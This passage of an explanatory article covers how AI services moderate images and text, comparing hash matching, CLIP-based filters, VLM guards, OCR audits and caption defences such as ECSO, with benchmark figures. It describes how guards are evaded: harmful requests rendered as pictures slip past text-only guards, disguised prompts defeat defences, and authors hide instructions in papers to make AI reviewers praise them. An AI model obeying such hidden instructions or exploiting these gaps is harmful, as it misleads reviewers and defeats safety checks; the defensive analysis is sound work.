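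With a single toxicity threshold, a classifier could miss abuse in Hindi while blocking harmless messages from African American users. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites a 2021 comparison in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also cites research from 2019 and 2021 showing that toxicity classifiers disproportionately flag African American English, as the word list used for C4 did.

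### "What is this?"

Suppose a user sends a picture and types "What is this?" The text classifier receives only those words. It correctly scores them close to zero in every category, and the message passes.

A text toxicity classifier reads only text, so it gives the same prompt the same scores whether the accompanying picture shows a mushroom, a wound or a page of written threats. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists separate interfaces for analysing text and images, and a combined one that is still in preview. A developer who calls only the text interface gets no information about the picture, even if the harmful part of the request is written inside it.

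Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because any setting strict enough to block "What is this?" would block it for every picture, including the mushroom. The system needs a second filter that receives the image.

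## Image safety classifiers

An image safety classifier is a trained model that scores a picture for categories of harm, such as nudity or violence, without receiving the accompanying text. Many services pair it with an older, simpler tool that recognises copies of known illegal images.

### Fingerprints of known images

A fingerprint-matching filter computes a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, for each uploaded image and looks it up in a list of codes for images that people have already reviewed. It does not estimate what the picture shows. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes very little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture.

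Meta's PDQ, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, summarises the pattern of light and dark in an image as 256 bits. Two unrelated images differ in about 128 of those bits, the number expected by chance, while an image and its resized copy differ in only a few. The filter counts the differing bits and reports a match when the count is below a chosen limit.

The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation both offer lists of fingerprints of reviewed images, which they can share with companies that could not lawfully hold the images themselves. False alarms are rare, because a match means the upload is nearly identical to a reviewed image. But newly created material has no fingerprint on any list, as the safety-software nonprofit ROOST notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for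 Transparency* (2026). Image generators have increased the amount of new material.

### Networks trained on fixed categories

Judging a new picture requires a trained network. An encoder turns the picture into a vector, and a final layer turns the vector into a score for each category, much as a toxicity classifier does with text. The developer chooses the categories before training and needs labelled pictures for each one.

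NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, was trained from scratch on about 160,000 labelled images, according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). Most competing classifiers build on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors, so its image encoder already captures a lot about what images show. NSFW_Detector ("not safe for work") adds a single trained layer on top of that encoder.

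Q16 also uses CLIP, but it compares each picture with two trained vectors instead of a list of harms. One vector represents "morally positive" pictures and the other "morally negative" ones, and the picture gets the label of the vector it resembles more. Q16 can therefore flag many kinds of disturbing content, but a reviewer can't tell from the label which kind it found.

### Distance from a forbidden concept

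CLIP also makes it possible to build a filter without any labelled pictures. A developer describes each forbidden concept in words, converts the words into a vector and measures how close each picture's vector comes to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(*v*, *c*) = (*v* · *c*) / (|*v*| |*c*|)

Here *v* is the picture's vector, *c* is the concept's vector, *v* · *c* is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |*v*| and |*c*| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

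The best-known filter of this kind came with Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. It checked finished pictures, but the same calculation works on uploads. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) reconstructed the undocumented filter from its code. The filter compares each picture with 17 concepts and blocks it if its similarity to any of them exceeds that concept's threshold. It also checks a few "special care" concepts, and a match with one makes the other 17 checks stricter. Bumblebee, a software library that includes a version of the filter, has three special-care concepts and adds 0.01 to each of the 17 scores when a picture matches one. According to a note in Bumblebee, the developers set every threshold by hand.

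Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a picture has the vector (1, 2, 2) and a forbidden concept has the vector (2, −1, 2).

- The product *v* · *c* is 1×2 + 2×(−1) + 2×2 = 4.
- Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 4 / 9, or about 0.444.
- With a threshold of 0.450, the score is 0.444 − 0.450 = −0.006, and the picture passes.
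- If the picture also matches a special-care concept, the score becomes −0.006 + 0.01 = 0.004, and the filter blocks it.

The developers published the 17 vectors but not the words behind them. Outsiders could run the filter but couldn't read from the vectors which concepts it blocked, whereas the owner of a keyword blacklist can at least read its entries. Boykis (2022) asked for a picture of dolphins and got a black square. She could trace the steps that led to the block, but they don't explain why dolphins resembled a forbidden concept. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, decided against using the filter in image-editing research because of its high false positive rate, though he considered it suitable for warning users.

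Part of the problem is that the filter measures how close a picture is to harmful concepts but not to harmless ones. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) proposes using a small added network to rearrange CLIP's vectors so that benign and harmful concepts are separated, then comparing an input with whole sets of both. The paper applies this method to prompts, but its criticism of one-to-one comparisons is equally relevant to the picture filter.

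### UnsafeBench

By 2024, researchers and companies were using these classifiers widely without knowing how well they worked outside their training data. Qu and colleagues tested eight of them on 12,932 pictures. They used 158 search terms to gather the pictures from the web and from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images. Three of the researchers labelled the pictures by hand, using 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E.

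Removing pictures that could not be classified, such as blurry ones, left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe. Agreement between the labellers was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Even a very good classifier would therefore disagree with some of the labels.

Five of the classifiers were conventional image filters, including MultiHeaded, which its developers had trained on AI-generated pictures. The other three were VLMs, which the researchers asked whether each picture was safe. The table gives F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for five of the 11 categories. A dash means the classifier had no output for that category.

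| Classifier | Categories covered | Sexual | Shocking | Violence | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 1 | 0.624 | – | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 1 | 0.785 | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector | 2 | 0.738 | – | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 5 | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.426 | – | 0.292 |
| Q16 | 9 | – | 0.784 | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | 11 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.590 | 0.210 |
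| InstructBLIP | 11 | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.615 | 0.333 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4V | 11 | 0.847 | 0.839 | 0.738 | 0.590 | 0.423 |

The classifiers did best on sexual and shocking pictures, where the harm is usually visible as bodies or gore. Hate was the hardest of the five categories, partly because it depends on knowing what a symbol means. Q16 caught 69% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V caught 86% but wrongly flagged 43%. Both missed the same 58 hateful pictures, some of which showed neo-Nazi tattoos. The harmless pictures in this category were difficult because the researchers had found them by searching for hateful material, so GPT-4V would probably wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary uploads.

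Most of the conventional filters did worse on AI-generated images than on web images. For sexual content, the Stable Diffusion filter fell from 0.833 on web images to 0.727 on generated ones, NSFW_Detector from 0.783 to 0.678, and NudeNet from 0.650 to 0.596. MultiHeaded improved from 0.692 to 0.815. This pattern suggests that the differences came from the filters' training images, not simply from generated images being harder to classify. Qu and colleagues found that the errors included many images in a painted style and many grids of small images, both less common among photographs from the web.

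Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice could also reverse the classifiers' verdicts. Qu and colleagues made such changes to pictures that each classifier had judged correctly. Random changes made almost no difference, but changes calculated to cause an error often succeeded. The conventional filters were more vulnerable than the two VLMs in this test.

GPT-4V had the best overall score, 0.709, but took about 50 minutes and cost about $20 to check 1,000 pictures. Its score also depended on the wording of the question, rising from 0.61 when the researchers only asked whether a picture was safe to 0.71 when they supplied their own definitions and told it to ignore its own.

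These results are now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues had already beaten it on their own benchmark, UnsafeBench, by training LLaVA, a small open model, on four-fifths of the images. On the remaining fifth, LLaVA scored 0.844 and GPT-4V scored 0.717. On five other image collections, the two were almost level, at 0.836 and 0.830. A single trained layer on top of CLIP scored higher on UnsafeBench, at 0.859, but averaged only 0.752 on the other five. A high UnsafeBench score is therefore weak evidence of how a model trained on that benchmark will handle a new service's uploads.

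### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

UnsafeBench contains no child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to possess in most countries. These laws also make CSAM classifiers hard to build and hard for outsiders to test. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) released one free to approved organisations, with a model card (a document describing how a model was built and how well it performs). ROOST calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier.

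OpenAI's classifier estimates whether a picture that matches no known fingerprint is abusive, and separately signals whether it may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases, according to Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*.

Developers without that kind of access often use a proxy that combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. This avoids handling illegal material but misses abuse that doesn't trigger both, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. The service in Hive's *CSAM Detection* limits what it keeps by converting each upload into a vector, permanently deleting the original and classifying the vector.

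OpenAI's card reports two kinds of evaluation, one of which is offline and uses a held-out set of labelled pictures that were kept out of training. The labels let OpenAI calculate recall. The card also has a section on deduplication, the removal of repeated pictures. If copies of a picture were in both the training data and the test set, the classifier could score well by recognising pictures it was trained on.

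The online evaluation uses pictures that people uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to be abusive.

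Online precision can be very different from offline precision, mostly because abusive images are far rarer among real uploads than in a test set. Harmless uploads also vary more than the harmless pictures chosen for a test. Recall is harder to measure online, since nobody has reviewed the millions of pictures that the classifier passed. OpenAI's comparison shows that the new tool finds about as many abusive images as the old one, but it doesn't show what share of all abusive images either tool finds.

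Three companies tested the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is precision for high-confidence flags only, the second depends on one company's rules for banning people, and the third is recall for one type of picture.

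The card also breaks recall down by the children's estimated age, race and sex, which reveals differences that a single figure for the whole test set would hide. The main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as showing Black children was therefore 38.7%, about 2.5 times the highest miss rate for any other group.

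Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could go undetected more often if the test set resembles reality. They point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which makes the cause harder to identify. Other vendors may do better or worse, but don't publish comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the gap and should now be expected to investigate and reduce it.

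ROOST also notes from the card that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. Organisations that want access must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. That requirement makes sense because the classifier's precision will vary between services.

### The closed label set

A CSAM classifier detects only CSAM, however accurate it becomes. NudeNet is similarly limited to nudity and has no output for extremism or self-harm. It correctly detects no nudity in a picture of a terrorist group's flag, so the picture passes. To cover flags, NudeNet's owner would have to collect labelled examples, add an output and retrain the model.

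This limit, called a closed label set, also affects current commercial services. OpenAI's moderation endpoint scores hate and sexual content involving minors only in text. A missing score for a picture in either category therefore does not mean that the picture is safe.

One remedy is to run several classifiers and block a picture if any of them flags it. Researchers often combined Q16 with NudeNet, because Q16 covers nine of the UnsafeBench categories and NudeNet adds the sexual category. Together they scored 0.665 across those ten categories, not far below GPT-4V's overall score, and were much cheaper to run. However, combining filters also increases false alarms. If two filters each wrongly flag 5% of harmless pictures and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags 9.75%.

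### Guards that take a written policy

Some newer image guards are VLMs that receive a written policy along with the image, as Qwen3Guard does with text. In principle, their owners can add a category by adding a paragraph to the policy.

Guards trained on one policy tend to keep applying it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* argues that most VLM guards struggle with categories missing from their training. The paper gives the example of LlavaGuard, whose developers trained it with several versions of a policy but kept the same underlying list of categories.

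The paper's own guard was trained on five policies with different sets of categories. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own verdicts and is rewarded for correct ones. They expected this to preserve more of the model's general knowledge than training it to copy finished answers. They also wrote a test with five other policies, ranging from very permissive to very strict, with categories that were not used in the guard's training.

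The most permissive of these policies allows a hateful image unless it also threatens or targets someone. The next policy forbids a profile picture with a Ku Klux Klan emblem. A guard that follows instructions should pass that picture under the first policy and block it under the second, while a conventional classifier would give it the same score both times.

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI similarly adapted its existing written policy on biological risks to images and had its monitor apply it, according to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. This approach is flexible but can be less accurate. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, which describes a text guard that works from a written policy, says that classifiers trained for a specific task can still do better. A service therefore still has good reason to train a dedicated classifier for a stable, serious category with plenty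 of labelled examples, such as CSAM.

### When the picture is not enough

Many exceptions in written policies depend on facts outside the picture. The second of the five test policies permits a Nazi flag in a documentary or museum exhibit but forbids displaying such symbols to promote a hate group. It also permits pictures of an accident in a news report but not similar pictures posted to shock people. Sometimes a caption or museum wall is visible in the frame, but if someone has cropped it out, a guard that receives only the picture lacks the context to determine whether the exception applies.

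Images of ordinary objects are even harder to classify, because nothing in them looks wrong. A photo of a kitchen knife on a chopping board could come with a question about sharpening it or a threat against a flatmate. A photo of a pill bottle could come from someone checking a dose or planning an overdose, and the rooftop photo in Palaskar and colleagues' example could be a holiday snapshot.

Anyone labelling these three pictures for a training set would correctly mark them all as safe. More training pictures wouldn't help, since the pill bottle looks the same whatever the user intends. The user usually reveals that intention in the typed message. Occasionally it is in the picture, handwritten on a note beside the bottle, but a classifier trained on objects and scenes may not be able to read it.

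## Reading the text inside images

An OCR audit extracts the text in an image and judges its meaning with a text classifier or a language model. It could catch the note beside the pill bottle, which text and image classifiers can both miss.

### The same words as text and as pixels

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with 100 harmful requests. They sent each request once as typed text and once as a picture of the same words with a fixed, harmless sentence typed alongside. They didn't disguise the wording, so anyone could read the requests in the pictures that a guard missed.

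Of the three guards they tested, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL accepts text and images together. The researchers also sent 200 harmless requests in both forms. Half were ordinary and half were "hard", meaning they resemble harmful requests. The table shows how many requests out of 100 each guard blocked.

| Guard | Sent as | Harmful | Hard harmless | Ordinary harmless |
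|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Picture | 99 | 81 | 11 |

Zhang and colleagues call the zeros blindness rather than inaccuracy. An inaccurate guard's verdicts still depend on its input, but the two text-only guards gave the same verdict on all 300 pictures, harmful or not. WildGuard blocked 87 more harmful requests than ordinary harmless ones when the requests were typed, but equal numbers of each when they were pictures.

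This result was inevitable because neither guard accepts images and the test software removed the picture before calling them. The experiment still shows that a guard with a perfect score on typed requests can offer no protection against the same requests in pictures. The researchers point out that the result doesn't apply to a system that runs OCR before the text guard.

### Who refused?

A user who sends a harmful picture past a text-only guard may still get a refusal from the model itself. InternVL3-8B, a small open VLM, refused 91 of the 100 picture requests when a text-only guard stood in front of it. With GuardReasoner-VL in front, the user got a refusal or a block all 100 times. The two systems look almost equally safe until the refusals are divided by source:

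guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

A block replaces the model's answer, so no request counts as both blocked and refused. The text-only guard blocked no requests and the model refused 91, so the guard's share was 0 / (0 + 91), or 0%. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 requests and the model refused the last one, so the guard's share was 99 / (99 + 1), or 99%.

Pixtral-12B, another open VLM, gave harmful answers to 60% of the picture requests when it had no guard. The figure was 59% with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3 and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

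Even if a guard accounts for a high share of the rejected requests, it may not have prevented much harm, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Measuring the harm prevented requires a second test with the guard switched off. The share itself is easy to calculate, since anyone who runs the system can already tell the guard's blocks from the model's refusals in the logs. OpenAI's 100% refusal rate for GPT-4V on screenshots combined blocks and refusals.

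### From picture to transcript

In an OCR audit, a detector first marks each region that seems to contain writing. The system usually straightens and enlarges these regions, and a recogniser then converts each one into characters.

If an OCR system gets 98% of characters right and its errors are independent, it reads an eight-letter word perfectly about 85% of the time (0.98⁸) and a 50-letter sentence about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). A keyword blacklist that needs an exact match will therefore miss some listed words in the transcribed text. One wrong letter is less likely to change how a toxicity classifier labels the text.

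The system next has to restore the reading order. The recogniser produces separate pieces of text with coordinates, and sorting them from top to bottom would mix the two columns of a newspaper page. Models that read directly from pixels can make a similar mistake. OpenAI reported that testers of GPT-4V found it sometimes merged two labels that were close together in a scientific diagram.

The system then joins the transcript to the typed prompt and sends the result to a judge, which can be any of the text classifiers or language-model guards described earlier. Labels showing which words the user typed and which were in the picture let the judge distinguish a threat from a request for help with one. If someone uploads a screenshot of the message "I will kill you" and types "My ex sent me this. What should I do?", a judge that receives only the transcript will probably block a person who needs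 help.

In an early public example, OpenAI checked both the typed prompt and the text inside images uploaded to GPT-4V. It extracted the text from images with an OCR tool and calculated moderation scores for it, to stop users from getting around the text filters by putting a request in a picture. Scoring the two texts separately closes the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured, because their pictures contained the complete request. It works less well when the meaning is spread over several pieces.

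Microsoft describes organisations that moderate the text in images before sending the images to a model such as GPT-4 Turbo with vision. This saves money, because they don't pay for the model to process images they have already rejected.

### Judging the pieces or the whole

Suppose a user photographs a page from a video game guide and types, "Can you explain this step?" In video games, a boss is a powerful enemy. The table shows how a text classifier might judge the pieces separately and then together.

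| Text that the classifier receives | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| "Can you explain this step?" | Pass |
| "How to kill the boss" | Block |
| "on level nine" | Pass |
| "Wait until he turns around" | Uncertain |
| All four, in order and labelled by source | Pass |

A system that blocks a request whenever one piece looks harmful will block this one, even though the joined text shows that the user is asking about a game.

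A classifier that scores each piece of text separately can also miss harmful content, since a harmful sentence may run over several lines that each look harmless. Joining the lines lets the classifier score the full sentence the model will read. The improvement depends on joining them in the right order, because the wrong order could change or destroy the meaning.

### What a transcript gains and costs

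Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured how much a transcript helps. They had the VLM itself, rather than a conventional OCR program, transcribe all the text in an image and describe anything else in one sentence. They tested harmful requests presented in six kinds of image, as well as hard harmless requests, and passed the transcripts to five guards. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of images each guard blocked.

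| Guard | Harmful images | Hard harmless images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | +17 | +28 |

The four text-only guards gained far more than GuardReasoner-VL, which already received the images. This suggests that most of the improvement came from giving the guards text they had never received.

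The guards differed much more in how many extra harmless requests they blocked than in how many extra harmful ones they caught. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 received the same kind of transcripts, but the share of harmless requests blocked rose by 69 points for WildGuard and 9 points for Llama Guard 3. In the typed test by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, they had blocked a similar share of hard harmless requests, 78% and 10% respectively, so a transcript seems mainly to extend a guard's existing false positive rate to pictures. A developer can therefore estimate the increase in advance by testing the guard on typed text. The increase is probably smaller for everyday pictures than the table suggests, since WildGuard blocked only 13% of ordinary harmless requests when they were typed.

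The researchers also tried rewriting the transcript before passing it to the guard. WildGuard blocked 92% of the harmful images when it got the raw transcript but only 42% when it got a paraphrase. Restating the underlying request in plain language worked better than paraphrasing but still worse than using the raw text. The raw transcript kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, the restatement about 40% and the paraphrase 25%. Rewriting discards words that the guard needs, even though it may make the text easier for a person to read.

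An OCR audit protects only against harmful text in pictures. *Blind, Not Weak* also tested an attacker who could choose the most effective of 11 disguises for each request. Five of the disguises used no image. With WildGuard alone, the attacker got a harmful answer to 77% of the requests. Adding transcription and restatement reduced this to 68%, and also checking the raw text reduced it to 43%. But the full system also refused 83% of the hard harmless requests. Without the raw-text check, the system took about 1.9 times as long as WildGuard alone.

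### OCR compared with image classification

A filter can also combine OCR with an image classifier. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage child-safety filter. The first stage classifies the picture and lists the objects in it. If the picture looks suspicious or contains text, the second stage sends the extracted text and the object list to a 7-billion-parameter language model, which never receives the picture.

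The developers tested the filter on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench. The image stage alone classified 80.27% of them correctly and took 11.7 milliseconds per image. The full system classified 81.40% correctly and took 120 milliseconds, about ten times as long. The gain was small, but most of these images could be judged from their visual content. The developers identified only 44 in which the harm, if any, was mainly in the text.

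On those 44 images, the full system caught all 25 harmful ones but also flagged 8 of the 19 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 42%. ShieldGemma 2, a VLM guard from Google, caught 21 harmful images and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. LlavaGuard caught 14 and wrongly flagged 7. Both VLM guards process the pixels directly but still missed harmful images, so accepting images doesn't ensure that a guard will act on the words in them. Panchal and colleagues cite earlier research in which VLMs attended to the people and laptops in cyberbullying images and ignored the overlaid offensive text.

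The comparison is too small to settle which approach is better. The developers tested their own secret system, chose the 44 images themselves and covered only one category of harm. They also didn't score the image stage alone on those 44 images, although that is where OCR should make the most difference. The test shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure of an OCR audit. If 4% of a test set depends on text, perfect OCR can raise overall accuracy by at most about four points. A service that receives mainly screenshots and memes could benefit much more.

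### Turning the whole scene into text

A transcript contains only the words in a picture. Caption-based auditing tries to fix this by having a VLM describe the whole scene, so that a text guard or the model's own safety training can respond to the description.

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) combines the two methods. It extracts the text from an image and writes descriptions of the image's main parts. It then puts the text, the descriptions and the user's prompt under separate labels in a template, and a model judges them together. On one benchmark, this reduced the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 to below 1.7%, though MiniGPT-4 is an older VLM and newer models may respond differently.

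The best-known caption-based defence is ECSO, short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On". The model first answers normally, then checks whether its answer is harmful. If it flags the answer, it describes the picture with the user's request in mind, then writes a new answer from the description and the request, without the picture. This is meant to help because a model's safety training usually works better on text than on images. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024) reported safety improvements of 37.6% on one benchmark and 71.3% on another with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

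Zhang and colleagues tested ECSO on harmful requests with disguised wording, typed next to an unrelated picture. A benchmark stores both the plain and the disguised version of each request, and they found that ECSO's measured benefit can depend on which one the test software gives it. This choice is easy to overlook, and in a real deployment ECSO would receive only the disguised version that the user sent.

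When ECSO received the plain request, it reduced the share of successful attacks by 8 to 38 percentage points across four combinations of model and disguise. When it received only the disguised request, the changes were −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none of them statistically significant. The largest reduction on a commercial model was 63 points, on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and it fell to 3 points with only the disguised request. ECSO still produced significant reductions of 15 to 27 points on other commercial models, in three of the seven combinations tested.

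The researchers then gave the plain request to one step of ECSO at a time. In the two combinations where the original effect was largest, most of it came from the final step, in which the model writes the new answer. The model often refused at that step because the harmful request was no longer disguised, even though ECSO was no better at detecting the attack.

This is strong evidence against trusting tests that give a defence the plain request, but weaker evidence against captions, because the pictures were unrelated to the requests and no caption could have helped. *Blind, Not Weak* included pictures that contained the request and gave ECSO only what a deployment would receive. With ECSO, the attacker with 11 disguises succeeded on 86% of requests, compared with 89% for the same model without a defence. This is a demanding test, because only one of the disguises has to work.

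Captions also leave things out. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) replaced images with captions in a test of everyday dangers. Two of the three models became no safer, and the third improved by only about 4.75%. The danger was often in a small visual detail that the caption didn't mention. Captions are written before anyone has judged the request, so they can omit the details that matter to it. A caption of a kitchen might mention the stove and the pans but not the cloth lying too close to the flame.

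### Long text

OCR may extract five words from a photographed sign, but it can extract thousands from a scanned contract. One harmful sentence in that contract is a tiny part of the text the judge receives. For example, if a classifier averages the vectors of 200 paragraphs, each paragraph contributes only 0.5% of the result.

*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (Zhao, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in scientific peer review, where some conferences now use AI models to write reviews. An author can hide instructions in a paper telling the model to praise it. The researchers compared ways of finding such instructions in a set of papers, two-thirds of which they had altered.

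| Method | Altered papers caught | Clean papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial moderation service | 0% | 0% |
| Language model judging the whole paper | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier using one vector for the whole paper | 0% | 12% |
| Classifier reading overlapping sections | 0% | 35% |
| Chunk-by-chunk search | 92.86% | 0% |

The successful method divides a paper into short chunks and turns each into a vector. It compares these with the vectors of known malicious instructions and retrieves the closest matches. A language model then checks whether each match is really an instruction to the reviewer, since a paper about AI security might just quote one. The system flags the paper only if this check confirms at least one match. In a separate test, the same approach caught about 90% of altered figures.

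The method also found the hidden instructions in all 17 real papers tested. GPT-4o, judging whole papers, found them in 11, and the moderation service found them in none.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the moderation service's failure to the length of the papers, but length can't be the whole explanation. Moderation services screen for hate, violence and similar harms, and a request for a good review contains none of these, so the service might have passed the instruction even if it had received nothing else. The classifier that read overlapping sections also caught nothing, although it never processed a whole paper at once. The chunk search seems to have worked because it combined short passages with examples of what to look for and a final check of the meaning.

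This suggests that an OCR audit should score a long transcript in overlapping passages as well as in full. Scoring passages makes a short harmful sentence easier to detect, while scoring the full text preserves context such as the level number in the game guide. More passages also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 passages (1 − 0.99²⁰).

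Some services check only part of a long transcript. Microsoft's combined image-and-text interface has an OCR option that analyses the detected text together with the picture. It recognises at most 1,000 characters per image and drops the rest. That is enough for a meme or a street sign, but a full page of print can contain two or three times as much. Developers who expect documents need to split each page into several images or use a separate OCR tool.

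### Text that OCR cannot read

OCR works best on clear, conventional print. Handwriting, unusual lettering, poor lighting and unfamiliar scripts make errors more likely. Thoughtworks' *Seeing beyond the pixels* found that all 34 moderation tools it tested, including OCR engines, fell short on stylised text that people can read. A VLM may still read words that OCR misses.

An empty transcript can mean that a picture contains no text or that the OCR program couldn't read it. The text judge gives both a clean score. A more careful system keeps the confidence scores from the detector and recogniser. If the detector finds writing but the recogniser can't read it, the system can treat the image as unchecked and send it to a person or to a guard that processes images directly.

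### When the scene changes the meaning

Even a perfect transcript may not be enough to recognise a hateful meme, because a guard also has to understand the picture and know which group the combination of words and picture insults. *SingGuard* (2026) compared guards on several collections of images, and hateful memes were the hardest for every model. No guard had an F1 above 0.87 on them, whereas the best guard averaged 0.91 across all the collections.

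The words "Free to a good home" are an advertisement when printed across a photograph of a box of kittens, but bullying when printed across a photograph of a classmate's face. An OCR audit gives both pictures the same score because it extracts the same words from each.

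## Why separate checks miss content that is harmful only in combination

A better OCR program, toxicity classifier or image classifier won't stop the "Free to a good home" joke about a classmate, because each can process its part correctly and still let the joke through.

### Labelling the parts and the whole

For each image-text pair in VLSU, Palaskar and colleagues labelled the image alone, the text alone and the two together. Each label is safe (S), borderline (B) or unsafe (U). Borderline content mentions a harmful subject, for example in a history lesson, without encouraging harm. The labels come in the order image-text-joint, so S-U-U means a safe image and unsafe text that are unsafe together.

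In this notation, compositional harm is S-S-U, meaning a safe image and a safe text that are unsafe together. The rooftop photograph with the sentence about falling is an example. The table compares it with three messages in which one part is harmful on its own.

| Pattern | Image | Text | Separate check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-U-U | A park | A typed threat | Text classifier |
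| U-S-U | A terrorist group's flag | "Write a slogan to go with this" | Image classifier with a category for extremism |
| U-S-U | A page of written threats | "Write another one like this" | OCR audit |
| S-S-U | A rooftop | "I've always wondered what falling feels like" | None |

An OCR audit could find the threats on the page because the picture contains them in full, so that example is not compositional harm. A closer check of the rooftop photograph alone would find only a rooftop, because the harm depends on the accompanying text.

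For GPT-4V, OpenAI used OCR to find harmful text inside images, but it addressed prompts whose text and image are harmful only in combination by adding multimodal examples to the model's training. In internal tests, the trained model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. That figure measures the model's own refusals, not the performance of a filter.

The notation also helps readers interpret benchmark results. Palaskar and colleagues classify the benchmarks MM-SafetyBench as U-U-U and VLSBench as U-S-U. Separate filters could in principle score perfectly on both and still miss every pair in SIUO and MSTS, two smaller collections of S-S-U pairs.

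All these labels are human judgements. When Palaskar and colleagues compared their annotators two at a time, the annotators agreed in 82.5% of comparisons on S-S-U pairs and 93.7% on S-S-S pairs.

### Five ways in which parts combine

In *ShieldVLM*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe five ways a harmless text and a harmless image can become harmful together. They count a text as safe if it contains no hate speech, misinformation, incitement or similar material, and an image as safe if it contains no hate symbols, pornography or other harmful imagery.

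| Mode | How the parts combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The image changes what a word refers to | "Odd clothing" next to people in traditional ethnic dress |
| Contextualization | The words keep their meaning, but the setting makes the behaviour wrong | A suggestion to tell jokes, with a picture of mourners |
| Metaphor | A symbol or slang term carries a hidden meaning | A picture of a clown, used to express contempt |
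| Implication | The two parts together suggest an intention or a consequence | Words about following someone, with a shadowy figure |
| Knowledge | The harm depends on a fact about religion, culture or custom | A plan to bring chrysanthemums, with a picture of a wedding |

In some cultures, people associate chrysanthemums with mourning. Neither the text nor the picture contains that fact, so a guard model must have learned it beforehand. This may be why most of the models that Cui and colleagues tested did worst on knowledge and metaphor and best on contextualization, where the relevant facts are usually visible in the text and picture. The modes overlap, though, because recognizing that people shouldn't joke at a funeral also takes cultural knowledge.

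Compositional harm can be physically dangerous even when the user has no bad intentions. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where the elevator is and supplies a picture of flames and smoke. Giving directions could put the user in danger, but a blanket refusal wouldn't help anyone get out. The paper proposes that a guard choose between allowing a request, adding a warning, asking for more information and refusing. A filter that can only pass or block has no good option here, even if it recognises the fire.

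### Why the recall is zero

Suppose a text filter and an image filter check each message separately, and the system blocks the message if either filter flags its part. The argument that this system misses compositional harm has three steps:
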